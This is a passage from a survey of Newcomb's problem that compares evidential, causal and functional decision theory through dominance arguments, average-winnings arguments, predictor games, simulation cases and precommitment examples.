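But using a fixed average can also lead to the choice that Egan found irrational. If, in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02, the value of surviving in a world without psychopaths is 90 instead of 20, the average probability is still 0.46, and pressing is worth 0.46 × (−100) + 0.54 × 90 = 2.6, slightly more than refraining. Paul would press, although nine out of ten people who press the button die. Dohrn allows him to give more weight to the dangerous possibility, and even to use 0.9 for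 both acts, in which case he refrains. Dohrn considers this flexibility an advantage and leaves open whether rationality requires any particular weighting, so what Paul should do in a case like this depends on the choice of weights.

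## Expected value, dominance and who ends up richer

People who take both boxes can defend the choice without using probabilities, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. People who take one box tend to cite the winnings of everyone who has played so far. Supporters of each theory have also designed games in which followers of the other theory lose money.

### The dominance argument

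The argument for two-boxing has three premises.

1. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and the choice has no influence on them.
2. Whether the box is full or empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing.
3. If one act pays more than another in every possible state, and neither act influences which state obtains, then it is rational to choose the act that pays more.

It follows that the chooser should take both boxes.

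Evidentialists accept the argument's assumptions about the boxes and the money but reject the general principle in premise 3, which philosophers call causal dominance. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning needs some restriction. Whether she passes or fails, the student in the exam case would be happier not studying, but she should still study. Causal theorists restrict the reasoning to states that the act doesn't influence, while evidentialists restrict it to states about which the act gives no evidence. A choice in Newcomb's problem doesn't influence what is in the box but is evidence about it, so only the causal theorist's version applies.

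Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, treats obedience to causal dominance as the defining feature of a causal theory. But Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue from counterexamples that causal dominance is false. They defend two-boxing with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to picking the option that is actually best. So refuting causal dominance would not be enough to show that one-boxing is right.

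If you would choose an act on learning that something is true, and would also choose it on learning that it is false, it seems you should choose it without finding out. This principle is hard to resist when a friend has seen into the box and always advises taking both boxes. Suppose the friend offers to reveal the contents instead. An evidentialist knows that she would take both boxes after either report, yet she takes only one if the friend says nothing, which seems perverse.

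An evidentialist can answer that this rule is the dominance principle with the friend's report in place of the contents of the box. Her choice is evidence about which report the friend would give. She would also pay to avoid the conversation, as she would pay the demon to keep the box shut. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that she should pay up to $799,000 if the predictor is 90 per cent accurate.

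### The argument from average winnings

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave the usual argument for one-boxing in premises in a 2012 article, which Weatherson quotes. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

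Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

The average winnings equal the evidential values of the two acts, which are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing when R = 0.9. Wells thinks the argument becomes circular if it relies on this fact, because assuming that rational agents maximize their expected return in this sense amounts to assuming EDT. He therefore recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and according to the argument, the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

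In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The two-boxers had no million in front of them when they chose, so they never had the option of taking it. Lewis borrowed from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if a skilled predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

He then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too. If they did, the argument from winnings would fail on anyone's view of rationality. To test this, he imagined the predictor announcing that from now on it will leave a million for whoever it predicts will act irrationally by EDT's standard. Let a and b again be the chooser's credences that the million is there given one-boxing and given two-boxing. There are three cases.

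- If a − b is below 0.001, EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. The predictor then rewards predicted one-boxers, so a chooser who trusts it must have a near 1 and b near 0. But then a − b is far above 0.001.
- If a − b is above 0.001, EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. The predictor rewards predicted two-boxers, so a must be near 0 and b near 1, and a − b is far below 0.001.
- If a − b is exactly 0.001, neither act is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Both credences must then be near 0, and Lewis counts this as a contradiction too.

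The game is impossible, because a convincing promise to reward an act makes that act rational according to EDT. A causal theorist can be sure, as she chooses, that people she considers irrational are about to be rewarded, but an evidentialist never can. Lewis regretfully concluded that the dispute was a standoff, since two-boxers may consistently say that their poverty proves nothing and one-boxers may consistently disagree. But the evidentialist's immunity to the taunt isn't much of an achievement, because it follows from defining the rational act as the one that brings the best news.

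### Whether one-boxers were offered better boxes

Wells develops Lewis's reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the day before, an observer looked at each player and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always collects $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always collects $1,000. Blue is far richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind each time, and Green could not have done better. Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then richer because people with that property get better boxes.

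The comparison leaves out a difference in what the players know. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Like Ahmed, Erica holds that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Blue knows the colour of his eyes. Among people who know that they have blue eyes, two-boxers win $1,000 more on average than one-boxers, so an evidentialist who compares people facing the same choice will agree that Blue should take both boxes. A chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the result of her own scan, and among people who don't know their results, one-boxers are much richer.

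Erica also uses this rule to discount the fact that Fred ended up richer than she did. Fred saw $1,000,000 through the side of a transparent box and still left the $1,000 behind, while Erica found the same box empty. They agree that he chose badly, and Erica says that his evidence was different from hers.

Ahmed and Price argue that if everybody knows in advance that a strategy will do better on average, it is rational to play it. Critics complain that one-boxers win more because they have more money in front of them. On Ahmed and Price's view, this doesn't matter, since anyone who one-boxes can expect to have more money in front of them too.

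Chloe objects that Erica is comparing two different runs of games. If each of them plays many times with a 90 per cent accurate predictor, the box is full in 90 per cent of the games a one-boxer plays and 10 per cent of the games a two-boxer plays. We can then work out what either act would earn in each run.

| | Box full | Average from taking one | Average from taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run a one-boxer can expect | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
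| The run a two-boxer can expect | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the amounts the two groups actually win, $900,000 and $101,000. Chloe thinks it is fair to compare only amounts in the same row, where two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. They agree on every figure in the table but disagree about whether a fair comparison must match players only on what they know, or also on what is in the box.

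Ahmed also argues that anyone who defends two-boxers in Newcomb's problem by matching players on their opportunities must say that certain opportunities exist in Frankfurt cases. In these examples from the free will literature, someone acts on his own, but a hidden controller would have made him do the same thing if he had been about to choose differently. A person who thinks that the agent in such a case has no opportunity to do otherwise can't use the defence.

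### Wells's coin toss

Wells accepts that good outcomes are usually related to good choices. He wanted a game in which everyone has the same opportunities but evidential and causal decision theory give different advice, and he thinks he has found one in which the evidentialist ends up poorer.

A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The player must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying seems absurd because it doesn't change what is in the box.

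After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for it and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects her to buy, the predictor turns the light off. In the other two cases it tosses a coin to decide. The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

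Eva follows EDT and knows that she will go on following it. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she sees that the light is on. If she buys, the forecast was that she would buy, and with that forecast the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. She is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free, the forecast was that she would, and the chance of a cheque is two thirds. Her expected gain is

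2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667,

so EDT recommends buying. If the light is off, taking the box free means a certain loss of $4,000. Buying it leaves a one third chance of the cheque, for an expected loss of $3,667, so EDT recommends buying again.

| | Light on | Light off | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | +$3,000 (a quarter of buyers) | −$3,667 (three quarters) | −$2,000 |
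| Take it free | +$2,667 (three quarters) | −$4,000 (a quarter) | +$1,000 |

Buyers do better than the others whether the light is on or off, but they do $3,000 worse overall because most of them see it off. Eva can work this out before she looks. She would like to take the box free but knows she will buy it if she looks, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average.

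Casey follows CDT. If x is her credence, after seeing the light, that the box holds the cheque, then taking the box free is worth $10,000x − $4,000 and buying it is worth $10,000x − $7,000. So she takes it free whatever the light shows, has no reason to avoid looking, and gains $1,000 a month on average. Wells stipulates that both players forget earlier rounds, so each choice seems to them like the only one.

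Wells thinks this comparison is fair because a fair coin settled what was in the box before the predictor acted, so Eva and Casey face a box containing the cheque equally often. Eva is $2,000 a month poorer than Casey because of what she does. From this Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice.

Wells's game needs a much better predictor than Newcomb's problem. He checks the figures at 99 per cent accuracy, where buying still comes out about $200 ahead whether the light is on or off. Below roughly 97 per cent, the light and the choice together are too weak as evidence to justify a $3,000 price, and Eva would take the box for free. A lower price reduces the accuracy required, so this is not a serious weakness. If the box cost $1,000, about 70 per cent would be enough, and Eva would still pay any fee below $1,000 not to look.

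One evidentialist reply is that Eva does worse than Casey because she can't commit beforehand to taking the box for free. Wells answers that Casey can't commit beforehand either, so this can't explain the difference.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also presents a case of his own in which causal theorists have the same opportunities as evidential theorists but end up poorer. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's central point is that Eva and Casey aren't in the same situation when they decide whether to pay. Eva has evidence that she will buy the box later and Casey has evidence that she won't, which affects whether the fee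 is worth paying. Once the light is on, buying has the higher average return among people who see what Eva sees.

Weatherson doesn't think this rescues the argument from winnings. In Newcomb's problem too, the two-boxer believes the opaque box is empty and the one-boxer believes it is full. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, then it was already unfair to compare their winnings. His answer is most convincing for choosers who already know which theory they will follow. Two undecided choosers in Newcomb's problem could have exactly the same evidence, whereas Eva and Casey differ over a later choice that neither can yet make.

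### Other games that cost evidentialists money

In 2008, Frank Arntzenius tried to show that following EDT can leave an agent poorer, using a series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. Before each game, the agent must bet either on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2. A perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she will win, she gets $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she will lose, she loses $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox every time, which loses an average of 70 cents a game, whereas betting on the Yankees every time would gain an average of 70 cents.

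Ahmed and Price reply that this argument mixes up two points of view. Before the prediction, the agent expects Red Sox bets to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. After the prediction, EDT recommends them, and among people who heard the same prediction, those who backed the Red Sox always do better. Wells agrees that the argument fails and adds that a causal theorist can't count on doing better. If she hears that she will lose, the more confident she is that she will back the Yankees, the more confident she must be that the Yankees will lose. This makes her choice unstable, and she too would pay to silence the predictor.

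Weatherson's own game is harder to dismiss. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, tries to guess how it landed. The demon has already predicted the player's strategy, meaning what she would say after heads and after tails. The player's payoffs, in utility, are as follows.

| | Up, demon right | Up, demon wrong | Down, demon right | Down, demon wrong |
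|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 40 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 28 | 40 | 44 | 0 |

After heads, any sensible player says "Up". After tails, the evidentialist reasons that if she says "Down", the demon probably foresaw it, will work out that the coin landed tails, and will leave her with 44. If she says "Up", the demon probably foresaw that she would say "Up" in either case, so it has to guess at random, which leaves her with an average of 34. She therefore says "Down". But this strategy reveals how the coin landed every time, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

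Causal theorists don't all agree about the tails case, because neither word is better whatever the demon predicted. A theory that Gallow proposed in 2020 recommends "Up". A player who follows it always says "Up", the demon learns nothing, and she averages

(40 + 400 + 28 + 40) / 4 = 127.

Ahmed's complaint about Wells doesn't apply here, because when the coin lands tails, both players have the same evidence and both expect to say "Up" after heads. The evidentialist does better after tails, getting 44 against the other player's 34. Oddly, she loses out after heads, where both players say "Up". She gets 40 and the other player gets an average of 220, because the demon has predicted a different strategy for each of them. An evidentialist could object that the other player had better opportunities after heads, which is the same defence that two-boxers give in Newcomb's problem.

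### Two boxes at a dollar each

Causal theorists face a similar threat from a simpler game. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Buyer and seller both believe her predictions are right with probability 0.75.

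A box that he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong about him, so his expected result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

If she is right more often than that, he loses more. EDT recommends that he keep his dollar.

The causal calculation uses his unconditional credences. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. These three add up to 1. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, which has probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. Together, these two probabilities come to

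2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes therefore has a probability of one half or more of containing money, and buying it is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. For example, a buyer with p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.1 values box 1 at −$0.10 and box 2 at $1.40. CDT recommends that he buy box 2, and anyone who knows the seller's record will expect him to lose.

The seller can still profit with much less accurate predictions. If she is right with probability 0.55 and puts $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills, the buyer expects to gain at least $0.05 from at least one box, but he loses about $0.055 on average.

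A causal theorist may reply that a rational buyer would toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, the buyer finds the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that, under CDT, tossing a coin never ranks higher than buying the better-looking box, so a buyer can follow the theory and never randomize. They also suggest that the seller could watch for coin-tossing and empty both boxes if she sees it. Randomizing would then lose money, and a buyer who follows CDT wouldn't do it. Some buyers also can't be unpredictable. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can work out what it will do. People are often predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

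Another reply is that the buyer's credences are unstable, like those of the man who meets Death in Damascus. But further reflection doesn't stop him from buying. His credences settle when he thinks each box equally likely to contain the money, and at that point CDT still values both at $0.50 or more. Jeffrey's test of ratifiability doesn't help either, because no option passes it. If the buyer has decided on one box, he would rather have the other, and if he has decided to decline, he should think that both boxes probably contain money and so would rather buy one.

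Some causal theorists might want to decline, and Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a way to do so and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the buyer considers several probability distributions reasonable and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If each box's probability of containing money could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the worst expected value of buying either box is −$0.25. Declining is worth $0, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is still $1,000 better than one-boxing under every distribution.

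This works because the dominance argument doesn't apply to the seller's offer. Buying box 1 is better than declining if the box contains money and worse if it is empty. A friend who could see into both boxes would never advise the buyer to decline, because at least one of them always contains $3. But the box she recommended would vary, and a buyer who can't hear her can't follow her advice. The case for buying therefore depends entirely on CDT's use of unconditional credences, which a two-boxer who relies on dominance can give up. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it does seem more damaging than Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could have kept his dollar, whereas a two-boxer can say that he never had a chance at the million.

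They also have a two-stage version, in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will accept. A causal theorist knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he treats that purchase like any other event he can forecast. He expects it to cost him $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality.

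The buyer on Monday is in much the same position as Eva, who pays $2,000 to stop herself from buying a box later. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Abram holds that both theories give inconsistent advice over time but that only CDT is open to a Dutch book of this kind. Eva sometimes finishes a round with a profit, but she ends every round $2,000 worse off than if she had kept the fee and taken the box free, just as the buyer ends up $0.20 worse off than if he had refused both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish the cases better by pointing out that an evidentialist who changes her mind has usually learned something in between, such as whether a light is on. The buyer's view of the boxes changes between Monday and Tuesday only because Tuesday's choice has become his present one. They add that philosophers need to do more work on what such sequences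 prove, and that the single offer is a problem for CDT even if the sequences prove nothing.

### What a long run shows about a single choice

Imagining many rounds is useful because the average result approaches the expected return as the rounds accumulate, which makes an uncertain choice nearly certain. But the expected return depends on how often each state comes up, and in these games that varies with the player's choice. When a coin toss alone decides what is in the box, a player who pays $3,000 for a box she could have had free is poorer because she paid, and both theories count this against her. In Newcomb's problem, the $799,000 difference between the two averages is a gain of $800,000 from the opaque box being full more often, minus a loss of $1,000 from leaving the transparent box. EDT and CDT disagree about whether that $800,000 should count in favour of one-boxing, and we can't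 settle that disagreement from the figures.

Chloe has trouble finding a long run that a causal theorist could accept as fair. Under her first rule, a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the run one should expect given that choice. This makes one-boxing irrational, as she hopes. But she and Erica have also played a game with two doors, in which an 80 per cent accurate predictor leaves $100 behind the door it expects the player not to choose. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20 a game, but would have averaged $80 by picking white in the same run. The reverse holds for someone who always picks white, so Chloe's rule makes both choices irrational.

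Chloe next considers picking each door half the time, which she values at $50. Erica points out that the predictor may be able to foresee which door Chloe ends up picking, and if so, Chloe will still average only $20. Chloe eventually concludes that rationality should be measured by how much wealth an agent creates over the long run, not by how much she ends up with. A one-boxer can reasonably object that separating wealth created from wealth received relies on the causal distinctions that she rejects.

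Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, holds that evidentialists' wealth in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate their theory, because the success does not generalize. Weatherson's coin game illustrates how much depends on the choice of game. If the payoff of 400 is replaced with any positive x, both players' strategies stay the same, and the evidentialist averages 42 while the other player averages (108 + x)/4. The evidentialist is therefore richer if x is below 60 and poorer if it is above 60. But the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when x is no longer a possible payoff, so neither theory gives a player deciding at that point a reason to care about x. Average winnings depend on x because they measure which theory a player would have done best to adopt before the coin was tossed.

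## Near-perfect prediction, simulation and choosing a policy in advance

Most of the predictors discussed so far are right about 90% of the time. Raising R from 0.9 to 1 widens EDT's margin in favor of one-boxing from $799,000 to $999,000 but doesn't change the dominance argument. One-boxing may seem more tempting when the predictor is almost never wrong, and Nozick called it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct". Greater accuracy could still matter if only an unusual kind of predictor could achieve it, or if complete certainty causes problems of its own.

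### A predictor that is never wrong

Neal sets aside the case of a perfect predictor (R = 1) because he doesn't see how one could exist in the real world or how a chooser could be absolutely certain of facing one. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb didn't insist on perfection. Being certain that the predictor is perfect may also make the chooser doubt the rules. In a 2004 article, McKay wondered whether she might reasonably conclude that her choice does influence the prediction, but went on to consider cheating instead. If she suspects influence or cheating, she can no longer treat the box's contents as settled, and a causal theorist could take one box.

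At R = 1, two of the four outcomes in the payoff table can't happen: leaving with $1,001,000 and leaving with nothing. CDT can still give them weight. An undecided chooser with q = 0.5 values one-boxing at $500,000, although she is certain that one-boxers get $1,000,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Functional Decision Theory*, using an agent named Carl who follows CDT. After Carl leaves with $1,000, someone asks him what would have happened if he had taken one box. He says he would have got nothing, which means he is imagining a perfect predictor making a mistake. A causal theorist can answer that a predictor that never makes mistakes might still be capable of one, and that this would have been its first. That answer is reasonable if the predictor merely has a flawless record, but much harder to defend if the problem makes mistakes impossible.

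Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a version of Death in Damascus in which Death is never wrong. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, and let it choose his city. This would raise his chance of survival from zero to one half. CDT still recommends against buying the coin, because it never ranks a coin toss between two acts above the act it rates higher.

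This is a strong case against CDT, but it doesn't depend on perfect prediction. If Death were right 90 per cent of the time, the coin would raise the man's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.5, and CDT would still advise him to refuse it.

### A chooser who may be a simulation

Neal thinks near-perfect prediction is a special case because of the method it would require. His category predictor could improve by using more attributes, but some people's choices depend on small accidents, such as whether an old memory resurfaces or their pencil lead breaks. He argues that to reach an accuracy of 0.9999, a predictor would have to scan the chooser's brain and body in great detail, then simulate her thoughts and surroundings on a computer, fast enough to fill the boxes before she begins to deliberate.

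Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious, and its thoughts are just like those of the real chooser. So someone deliberating can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Neal first made this argument in 2006, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a similar one. In 1979, Lewis described predicting a person's choice by watching an atom-for-atom replica, but he didn't consider that the chooser might be the replica.

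If she is the real person, the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares only about how much the real person receives.

| | She is the real person | She is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
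| Effect of one-boxing instead of two-boxing on the real person's payout | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse if she is the simulation. The $499,500 figure doesn't depend on R, since neither effect depends on what the other version of her does. EDT also favors one-boxing, by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the causal figure, because EDT also counts her one-boxing as evidence that the other version will take one box.

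CDT can recommend one-boxing even when her credence that she is the simulation is far below one half. If s is that credence, one-boxing is better when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, that is, when s is above 1/1001.

### How much the simulation argument proves

A predictor can sometimes forecast a person's choice without simulating her. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor that works from notes on scratch paper, and anyone who knows that Carl follows CDT can work out that he will take both boxes. Neal's claim is more plausible for a mixed population. If a predictor had to guess at random for one participant in a hundred, it would get about half of those guesses wrong, so its overall accuracy couldn't exceed about 0.995.

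Simulation might also not be accurate enough. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a less detailed copy would be accurate enough to predict their choices. Neal suspects that, for some people, even a good simulation would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the person. If he is right, it may be impossible to predict everyone almost perfectly. A predictor could exactly copy an AI program that runs on a digital computer, but Neal treats that as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two computers running the same program would contain two conscious beings or one.

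The argument also fails if simulations are not conscious. A chooser who knows she is conscious could then be sure she is the real person. Neal accepts that CDT would recommend two-boxing in that case, as it does when the predictor uses categories.

The assumption about what the chooser cares about is less secure. In the standard problem, she wants money for herself. A simulation will never receive any, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. A chooser who wouldn't care about the real person if she were a simulation should decide as if she were real, and EDT and CDT would then disagree as usual. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, and perhaps incoherent, because the simulation and the real person have nearly identical thoughts. Concern for the real person seems natural, but the original problem doesn't include it.

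Neal concedes that some people will say this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the chooser can't be sure the boxes were filled before she chose. He replies that, if so, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. On either view, the intuition that one-boxing is right when the predictor is nearly perfect gives EDT no special support, because CDT would recommend one-boxing in any such case that could occur. This conclusion depends on his claim that such accuracy requires simulation. Someone who thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy of 0.9999 by studying character can still regard the intuition as evidence for EDT.

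### Three unreliable simulations

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run three of them and go by the majority. Neal supposes that the real person and all three simulations randomize independently, each taking one box with the same probability p. At least two simulations take one box with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The real person's average payout is $1,000,000 times this probability, plus $1,000 × (1 − p) for the times she takes both boxes. The best value of p is about 0.99983, which gives an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would get by always taking one box. She gains because she occasionally takes the extra $1,000, while two simulations are very unlikely to take both boxes in the same round.

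The chooser would arrive at the same p herself. She has a one in four chance of being the real person, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. Otherwise she is a simulation, and her choice affects the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000,

which is zero at the same value of p. If p were slightly higher, two-boxing would be better, and if it were slightly lower, one-boxing would be.

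Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always make the same choice. But they all adopt the same p, so the result doesn't count against treating them as sharing a policy.

### Binding oneself before the forecast

A policy specifies what an agent will do in each situation she might face. Even under CDT, choosing a policy in advance can lead to a different act than choosing once the situation arises.

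Suppose someone offers the chooser a contract that will force her to take one box, and she can sign it before the predictor examines her. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and takes the contract into account, signing is worth $900,000. If she doesn't sign, she will follow CDT and take both boxes, which is worth $101,000. CDT therefore recommends paying up to $799,000 for the contract, because signing it influences the prediction. If she signed after the boxes were filled, she would only lose $1,000. The contract would also be useless with a category predictor that based its prediction only on her height and birthplace.

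*Functional Decision Theory* describes a 2010 argument by Yudkowsky in which an agent who follows CDT is offered two contracts, one to one-box and one not to smoke. She would eagerly sign the first but refuse the second, because it wouldn't change her genes. Newcomb's problem and the smoker's case therefore differ in a way that she takes into account before the prediction but ignores afterwards.

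An agent can benefit from binding herself by contract in advance, even if she will see what is in both boxes before she chooses. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Without a contract, she would take both boxes whether she follows EDT or CDT, so she usually finds only $1,000 and averages $11,000. If she binds herself to leave the $1,000 whenever she sees the million, she averages $990,010. This includes $10 from the 1 per cent of cases in which the million is missing and she takes the $1,000.

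Another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. Under both EDT and CDT, he should not pay after he reaches safety, so he can't honestly promise to, and she leaves him behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people think the hitchhiker should pay but that a chooser who can see the million should take both boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure.

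They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept instead that rational advice can change over time. Getting from signing to acting requires a further argument, because signing before the forecast makes it more likely that the million will be there, whereas leaving $1,000 behind after seeing the million doesn't affect whether it is there.

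### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply this argument using functional decision theory, or FDT. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. Under FDT, she asks which output would have the best results, taking into account every place where something computes the function or accurately predicts its output.

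Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but if both work properly, they must give the same answer. Likewise, an accurate model of the agent must give the same answer as she does. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence", and it doesn't require any signal to travel back in time.

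The three theories calculate the expected value E(V) of an act a differently:

EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(output of the decision function = a)).

Here "do" means setting something from outside and changing only what depends on it. FDT sets the function's output, which changes the act and any accurate forecast of the act. In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore gives each act the same value as EDT does. But in the smoker's case, the gene doesn't depend on the output of her decision function, so under FDT, as under CDT, she should smoke.

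The tickle defence can lead EDT to recommend smoking in the smoker's case, so a clearer example is one that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains this rule.

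Under EDT, she should pay. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1,000,000. This holds even if she knows her own motives perfectly, so the tickle defence doesn't help. Under CDT, she should refuse, because paying won't affect the termites. FDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. The output of her decision function affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites.

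Suppose that the chance of termites was 1 per cent before the letter. The two policies then have these expected costs:

pay on receiving the letter: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

People who pay receive the letter only when their houses have no termites, so they are paying for good news that was already true.

### Objections to functional decision theory

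An FDT agent has to consider what would happen if a function returned something other than what it does return. If the function is deterministic, this is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159, and no one has a satisfactory account of how to reason about it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may be almost certain what her decision function will return. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, replies in effect that the problem isn't peculiar to FDT, since any deterministic procedure must evaluate acts that it will not choose. That is true, but a CDT agent can evaluate those acts by imagining a different physical act, without supposing that mathematics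 is different.

FDT also requires the agent to know what depends on her decision function. MacDermott and colleagues note that, in principle, an agent could learn what she needs to apply CDT from a randomized experiment, and what she needs to apply EDT by observing similar agents. No comparable method exists for FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be FDT's largest open problem. Even in Newcomb's problem, it is unclear whether the forecast of a category predictor, which doesn't model anyone's reasoning, depends on the chooser's decision function or is merely correlated with it, like the smoker's gene. FDT gives no definite advice about this predictor until someone settles that question.

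Another objection is that FDT can recommend an act that the agent knows will be disastrous. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless he pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 0.09 per cent of refusers will pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim who has already received the blackmail letter and will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because agents who refuse lose less on average. A critic can agree that it is better to be such an agent and still hold that refusing is irrational for this victim, because he gains nothing from the blackmail his policy has prevented in other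 cases.

Their main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it do better overall. They limit this claim to "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend only on what agents do, but they have no precise definition of fairness. They imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, even though her outcome depends only on what she does.

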